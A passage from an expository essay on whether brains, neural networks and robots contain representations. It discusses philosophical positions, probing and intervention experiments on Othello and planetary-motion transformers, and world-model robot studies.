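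Machery's map shows that a representation can exist when nobody is using it, but not that one can exist without any connection to users, because people made the map according to conventions others could follow. Krakauer's view has the odd result that people have almost no representations of their own past until they think about it.

Grammar can explain why someone overlooks the user of a representation, but it explains the whole dispute poorly. English turns the verb "promise" into a noun just as it does "represent", and hardly anyone looks for promises inside the head. Harvey, Millikan and Bechtel all noticed that the user had been left out, and they still reached different conclusions.

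### What each side wants to explain

Krakauer wants to explain how people can contemplate black holes or invent a world such as Narnia. In an abstract for a debate, he wrote that most intelligent behaviour needs no representations, and that an arctic fox survives without wondering what ice is. He would reject almost everything that neuroscientists call a representation, because it does not explain that ability. Ramsey wants to use representations to explain mistakes, as the result of a representation being false. Many neuroscientists want a short way to say that they can read information from a group of cells. Engineers often care most about whether a state helps a network do its task.

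The standard of evidence for a representation depends on the purpose. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) is now a common reference for testing whether neural activity represents something. Sprevak and Fallon report that Krakauer and Ramsey argue that treating the activity as merely a link in a causal chain gives the same benefits as calling it a representation, and that the evidence should include how higher-level processes use the activity. Kenneth Aizawa objects for a different reason, arguing that scientists can also infer representations they have not measured, because these would best explain an animal's behaviour.

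Differences of purpose, unlike the other explanations, account for why people still disagree when they accept the same facts, as they did about the Watt governor. Someone who asks what is special about minds and an engineer who compares control systems may reasonably prefer different definitions of representation. Neither is mistaken unless one of them claims that theirs is the only proper definition.

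### Reform, elimination or toleration

Reformers want to make the concept more precise. Baker called himself a "hopeful reformer" and would reserve the word for cases in which evidence about evolution, development or learning supports talk of error. The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, an essay by sixteen scientists and philosophers who often disagree about representation, proposes a catalogue of the word's senses so that scientists can say which one they mean.

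Scientists have reformed a concept before, but they took hundreds of years to turn everyday talk of hot and cold into the modern concept of temperature. Cao pointed out that researchers who used the concept did this work, not philosophers advising them from outside. Machery has become sceptical of reforms from outside, because users soon ignore or change the new definition. The précis says that neuroscientists seem uninterested in clarifying the concept of representation, but on the podcast Machery said that they return to the question on social media every third week. The obstacle may be a lack of shared purpose more than a lack of interest.

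Those who favour elimination can cite phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. They can add that the survey's respondents already preferred causal and informational descriptions, so neuroscientists would not need to invent a new vocabulary. But chemists gave up phlogiston because oxygen explained burning better, and no rival theory has yet done this for the brain's maps and plans. Neuroscientists would also still need to distinguish information that is present in the brain from information that the brain uses, and some would probably continue the same dispute under a new word.

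Tolerating different meanings of "representation" is the easiest option, but the comparison with genes is weaker than it looks. Biologists who mean different things by "gene" can usually point to a particular stretch of DNA. Neuroscientists can point to a recording of neural activity, but the recording does not settle whether the activity stands for anything. Favela also worries that when researchers use mental words for processes that are not mental, the public and research funders may take those words literally.

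Scientists can tolerate different senses of "representation" and still say which one they mean. A scientist who writes that a weighted sum of an area's activity distinguishes faces from houses tells readers more than one who writes only that the area represents faces. The first scientist can still use the shorter phrase afterwards, and nobody has to agree on a definition. This follows Cao's rule of keeping the senses apart and seems the most practical option for everyday research, although it doesn't answer the philosophers' question of how one thing comes to be about another.

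An experiment could show whether the word is useful beyond this. *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026), which renews the objection that concepts do more than sort things, describes a study by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. One group read about what the parts of a simple system are for, another read about how the parts work, and the two groups reasoned differently about what caused what. Researchers could likewise tell some neuroscientists that an area represents faces and others only that it responds to them, then compare the experiments they propose and the conclusions they draw. If the neuroscientists told that the area represents faces proposed better experiments, eliminating the word would hurt research. If they mostly drew conclusions that the data did not support, there would be better evidence for Krakauer's complaint than his students' confusion.

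## Neural networks and language models as new test cases

Neuroscientists usually record a small sample of an animal's brain cells, and they cannot replay a moment with one cell changed. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can read the activity of every unit, change it, and run the same input again, which ought to make it easier to find out whether a network contains representations. The best-studied cases are language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, and smaller networks that learn in the same way to predict moves in board games or the paths of planets.

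### Finding a board inside a network

In 2022 Li and colleagues trained such a network on the game of Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and they capture a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own, so which moves are legal depends on the whole board. The network received only lists of moves, such as "A4, E6, B3", without the rules or any view of the board, and learned to predict the next move. Yetman (2025) reports in *Representation in large language models* that up to 99.99% of its moves were legal. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, so it cannot simply have been repeating memorised sequences.

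The researchers used probes to test whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as who holds a certain square, from the activity of one network layer. Training changes the probe but not the network. If the probe becomes accurate, the activity carries information about that fact.

An invented example shows why a probe's success does not establish that a network uses the information the probe detects. Suppose a network layer has three units. Their activities are 3, 1 and 5 when a square holds a disc of the player about to move, and 1, 3 and 0 when it holds an opponent's disc. The first two units feed the next layer, but the third has no onward connections. A probe that subtracts the second activity from the first, and outputs "mine" if the result is positive, is always right. A probe that reads only the third unit is also always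 right. If an experimenter changes the first two activities from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3, the rest of the network behaves as if the opponent held the square. Changing the third from 5 to 0 has no effect. Both probes detect information about the square, but the network uses only the information in the first two units.

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the Othello board as "mine", "yours" or "empty", using only weighted sums of the network's activity. They then intervened on the network by adding numbers to its activity at each layer to change one disc from "yours" to "mine". The network received the same list of moves as before, but it now predicted moves that suited the altered board.

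### What probes and interventions leave open

A powerful probe may compute the information itself from a pattern that the network could never use, so researchers prefer small, simple probes. But a simple probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent, as is the failure of the weighted sums that neuroscientists use.

A probe can also pick up the wrong feature. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activity of a language model, LLaMA, to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time. On negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, and some probes did worse than chance. The probes had apparently learned some feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

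Interventions are stronger evidence, because they show that the activity affects what the network does. But if an edit changes nothing, the activity may still have been a cause of the network's behavior. Yetman compares this to a house that lightning and a grease fire set alight at once, when either alone would have burned it down. An edit may also disturb something else that the same units carry. In 2023 the philosopher Harding proposed checking for this by changing the information about one property and testing whether probes for other properties still give the same results.

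The technique also works on large language models. In 2024 researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its maximum observed level, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and identified itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the pattern has a function related to the bridge, but it leaves open whether the pattern is about the bridge or about the words people use for it.

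### Harding's three criteria and Yetman's four

Harding offered her criteria to researchers in language processing, who often said that a network represented a property, such as grammatical number, because a probe could detect it. She holds that a pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Probes can test the first condition and interventions the second. Philosophers have traditionally required the third, but *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which asks when a model has beliefs, calls it redundant for its purposes.

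On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour concerning the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman holds that the four conditions are together sufficient, but does not claim that all are necessary. Yetman also holds that the Othello network meets them.

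Yetman leaves out misrepresentation because accuracy and success do not always go together. A map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly will serve a driver who stays on the highways. The example is convincing, but the map does misrepresent most of the city. The example therefore shows that a false representation need not lead to failure, but it gives no reason to think that something incapable of being false could be a representation.

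The four conditions are also easier to meet than Yetman suggests. The arm angle of Watt's governor carries information about the engine's speed, and the valve exploits that information to keep the speed steady under changing loads. Yetman cites van Gelder when describing behaviour that works by continuous feedback without internal proxies, so the account seems to count as representational a case that it was supposed to contrast with representation.

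The conditions do rule out the rival view that Yetman mainly has in mind, that a language model is a look-up table matching stored inputs with stored outputs. Such a table has no output for an input it does not contain. In a 2022 experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty pairs of colour names and numerical codes from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. The researchers then changed all the codes in a way that kept the relations between the colours, so that the pairs were unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data, and it scored 36%. When they scrambled the pairs at random, it scored 13%. The model seems to have relied on the relations between the colours.

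Yetman adds that success alone never proves that a system uses representations. A driver who collects her children from school by an unfamiliar route may have a map, but she may instead have tried every road or always turned right.

### Planets without gravity

The strongest evidence against generous interpretations of such success comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pointed out that a probe may be able to read several facts from a network's activity but can't show which ones the network uses. They therefore tested how a trained network generalizes from a few new examples to cases it has not seen.

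One test uses a counter on a line of five positions. The counter starts at the left end and can step left, step right or stay put, so "right, right, left" and "stay, stay, right" both leave it at the second position. The experimenters randomly gave each position a label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on a few labelled sequences. A network that works with positions should give these two sequences the same label. The experimenters scored this on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48, against 0.27 for one without the earlier training. Yet the first transformer's top prediction for the next move was always legal. In the board game Othello, the earlier training gave the transformer no advantage, with scores of 0.70 and 0.71, though some other types of network did gain from it.

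Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Its answers were poor. A program that searched for the formula that best described them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five did not include distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when it was run on the answers of a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

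This result shows that it is possible to predict data very well without knowing the law that produced them. Kepler, for example, described the planets' orbits as ellipses without knowing the law of gravitation. But the result does not show that the network has no representation of the orbits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps and treated every step as a separate word, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were no more related than distant ones. Probes of the released network recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. A network that records positions poorly can hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

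Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on the plain coordinates of one planet circling a fixed sun, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With only two, the network more or less has to compute something like the force. For example, if a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1 had a horizontal coordinate of 0.98 at the last time step and has 1.00 now, it would reach 1.02 by moving in a straight line. In the units of the experiment, gravity pulls it back by the force times the square of the time step, or 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which gives the correct 0.98. Probes of this network recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. When the network could use a hundred positions, probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse instead, with an R² of about 0.998, and the network's long-range predictions were better.

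These networks had an easier task, because the sun's pull followed the same formula in every system, whereas Vafa and colleagues had varied the masses. The evidence also comes only from probes, which can detect information in a network without showing that the network uses it. Probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 even from the network that apparently worked with ellipses. Still, the result shows that asking whether a network has learned the underlying world is too coarse. Both networks predicted the same planet's motion, one by something like Newton's method and the other by something like Kepler's. Liu and colleagues credit only the Newtonian network with true understanding, but a philosopher who asks only for an internal stand-in that fits its target has no reason to prefer it.

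### Who uses the Othello board?

Harvey insisted on asking who uses a representation and to whom it represents something, and the same questions can be asked about the Othello result. The vehicle is a pattern of activity, and Nanda and colleagues assigned it the content that a certain square is "mine".

The researcher is certainly one user of the pattern. The researcher trained the probe, chose the categories and read the answers, as a forester reads tree rings. The choice of categories affected the results. Li and colleagues had sorted squares into "black", "white" and "empty", and only more complicated probes succeeded with those categories. If researchers were the only users, the pattern would represent the board only to them.

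The intervention suggests that the activity has another user, the later layers of the network, which turn it into a choice of move. When Nanda and colleagues altered the activity, the choice changed to suit the altered board, so no little person is needed to read the activity. Harvey would still observe that the researchers drew the boundary between the layers that write the pattern and those that read it. Because they edited every layer, the experiment does not favour one place for that boundary.

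Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game the network often computes its next move before it computes the state of the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by that stage. A probe can still read the board from the later activity, but the choice of move no longer depends on it. The network may therefore use the same kind of pattern in the opening but not near the end.

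It is less certain what the pattern represents to the later layers. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, the results often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of moves, which is all a network needs to choose a legal move. On an account like Millikan's, in which the user's success determines a representation's content, the pattern may represent which moves are legal as much as where the discs are. The same puzzle arises over whether the frog's cells represent flies or small dark spots. In the network too, experimenters can alter every unit without settling the question.

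### Can a network be wrong by its own lights?

One tradition in philosophy holds that to represent something is to carry information about it. On this view, probes nearly settle whether language models represent the world, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that nothing special prevents them from doing so.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) set a much higher standard in *What does it mean to represent?* They think a system represents something only if it could discover its own mistake. If you take a white powder for salt, you expect it to taste salty, and you change your mind when it does not. They deny that a feed-forward network, in which signals run only from input to output, can do anything like this. A network that estimates people's ages from photographs may have learned to detect wrinkles. If it classifies a young person with painted wrinkles as old, we would call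 that a mistake, but the network has correctly detected wrinkles.

This is a good argument about a network that gives one answer and stops, but it applies less clearly to a language model. Each word a model produces becomes part of its input for the next, so a later step can contradict an earlier answer and correct it. It is unclear whether such a correction reflects an expectation about the world or only about texts. The standard is also demanding for animals, since a frog that snaps at pellets may never find out that they are not flies.

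In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Yiling Wu asks how a physical system that represents nothing first comes to represent something. Every animal that scientists have studied had already made this change. Wu argues that language models are the first systems to perform well on cognitive tasks without clearly having made it. Wu distinguishes between natural signs, statistical encodings that compress regularities in data, and representations in a fuller sense. These representations are directed at a target, the system's use of them depends on what they are about, and the system can register, through its own organisation, that they are wrong.

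Wu objects that existing theories explain such states by assuming a system already organised to have them. On Dretske's theory, for instance, learning gives an internal sign the function of indicating something, but Wu argues that a system able to acquire this function must already have the right organisation. The objection would be decisive if that organisation had to include representations, but the training of neural networks suggests that it need not. A network's connections begin as random numbers, and a simple rule adjusts them whenever the output is wrong. Using a probe, Liu and colleagues found almost no information about position in an untrained network and more as training went on.

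Wu could reply that only a statistical encoding has emerged here, but that reply depends on what would count as evidence of something more. In the Othello network, moving the activity from "yours" to "mine" changes both its place in a statistical pattern and what it is about, and later layers respond appropriately. Wu's distinction gives no way to tell which change they respond to. The requirement that the system can register its own errors is easier to test, but the Othello experiments did not test it.

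### Robots that imagine and robots that only look

Robots can now learn from video and demonstrations what Brooks's group wired by hand. Many use a single large network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bin", into movements. Like Allen, these robots have no map to consult and no separate planner. Others use a network that first generates a short video of what should happen next, then computes the movements needed to bring it about. These are much closer to the older design, in which a robot models the world before it acts, although their model comes from training and contains no symbols.

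In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a robot needs to imagine the future before it acts. They trained a network to predict both video and movements, but had it skip the video prediction when it controlled the robot. On more than fifty simulated two-armed tasks, it succeeded as often as versions that imagined the future first. On a physical robot it responded in 190 milliseconds, less than a quarter of the time taken by existing systems that imagine the future first. A version that had never learned to predict video succeeded only 83.8% of the time.

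In November, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) found in *iWAM* that the answer depends on how familiar the task is. They trained both kinds of robot on the same demonstrations, then tested them on tasks new to both, such as putting a can into a mug, and in new surroundings.

| Test | Success without imagining the future | Success after imagining it |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, tasks from training | 91.8% | 90.6% and 91.3% (two designs) |
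| Kapoor and colleagues, tasks from training | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Kapoor and colleagues, new tasks in simulation | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| Kapoor and colleagues, new tasks on a real robot | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The robots that did not imagine sometimes handled the wrong object, or gave up on the right one after a missed grasp. The tests covered only six new tasks, with twenty trials each, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

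These results support Brooks for practised tasks, where a robot can respond to what it sees and a picture of the future adds almost nothing. For unfamiliar tasks, they count against a literal reading of his title. The imagined video stands in for something absent, guides the robot's movements, and can be wrong, so it meets Haugeland's strict definition of representation as well as the looser ones. Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model is limited here because a robot cannot sense the future.

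The robot can act without the finished video, however. A video generator starts from random noise and refines it in many steps, and each starting noise leads to a different predicted future. Kapoor and colleagues trained a network so that one pass from such a starting point gave the movement network enough to act on. This worked nearly as well as generating the full video, with about a sixth of the delay. The result fits Brooks's 1991 position, which allowed partial models in whatever form the task required.

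The term "world model" can also suggest more than a system has. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes "implicit" world models as regularities stored in what a network has learned, with no explicit account of how one state of the world leads to the next. A robot cannot consult such a model instead of looking, as Shakey did with its model of a room. Even networks that generate video may keep no lasting record of a scene, which the computer scientist Vincent Sitzmann calls the "goldfish problem" in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*. In a simulated game, a player who looked at a mountain, turned away and turned back might find that it had vanished or changed shape. Toto, by contrast, kept a lasting map, though it contained only a handful of landmarks.

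Brooks remains sceptical of learned robots, for reasons that have little to do with representation. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that robots trained on videos of human hands lack the data on touch and force that skilled handling needs. He adds that earlier successes of machine learning relied on engineers preparing the input in ways based on human hearing and sight. In a mid-2026 blog post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he wrote that no laboratory had shown a robot that could get around almost any American home, and that the "homes" in demonstrations were film sets with wide, clear walkways.

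In the 2025 essay, Brooks also concedes that language models succeeded with "none of the long expected grounding" in experience of the world, which surprised him and most other researchers. A program that answers questions well after learning from text alone, without sensors or motors, is a strong counterexample to his physical grounding hypothesis of 1990, unless one denies that answering questions takes intelligence.

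Müller's essay suggests a different test of whether the new robots support Brooks, though it was written in 2007, before they existed, and released as a preprint only in 2025. Müller thinks Brooks was really attacking central control, and that the talk of representation was a distraction. By that standard, it is doubtful that a robot run by one network of several billion connections follows Brooks's approach, even if it never imagines anything. All its movements come from a single trained system, whereas Allen had separate control layers that competed for the wheels, and a builder could add layers without altering the ones below. But the network has no inner agent that surveys the representations and decides what to do, and Müller thought Brooks had rejected the idea of such an agent.
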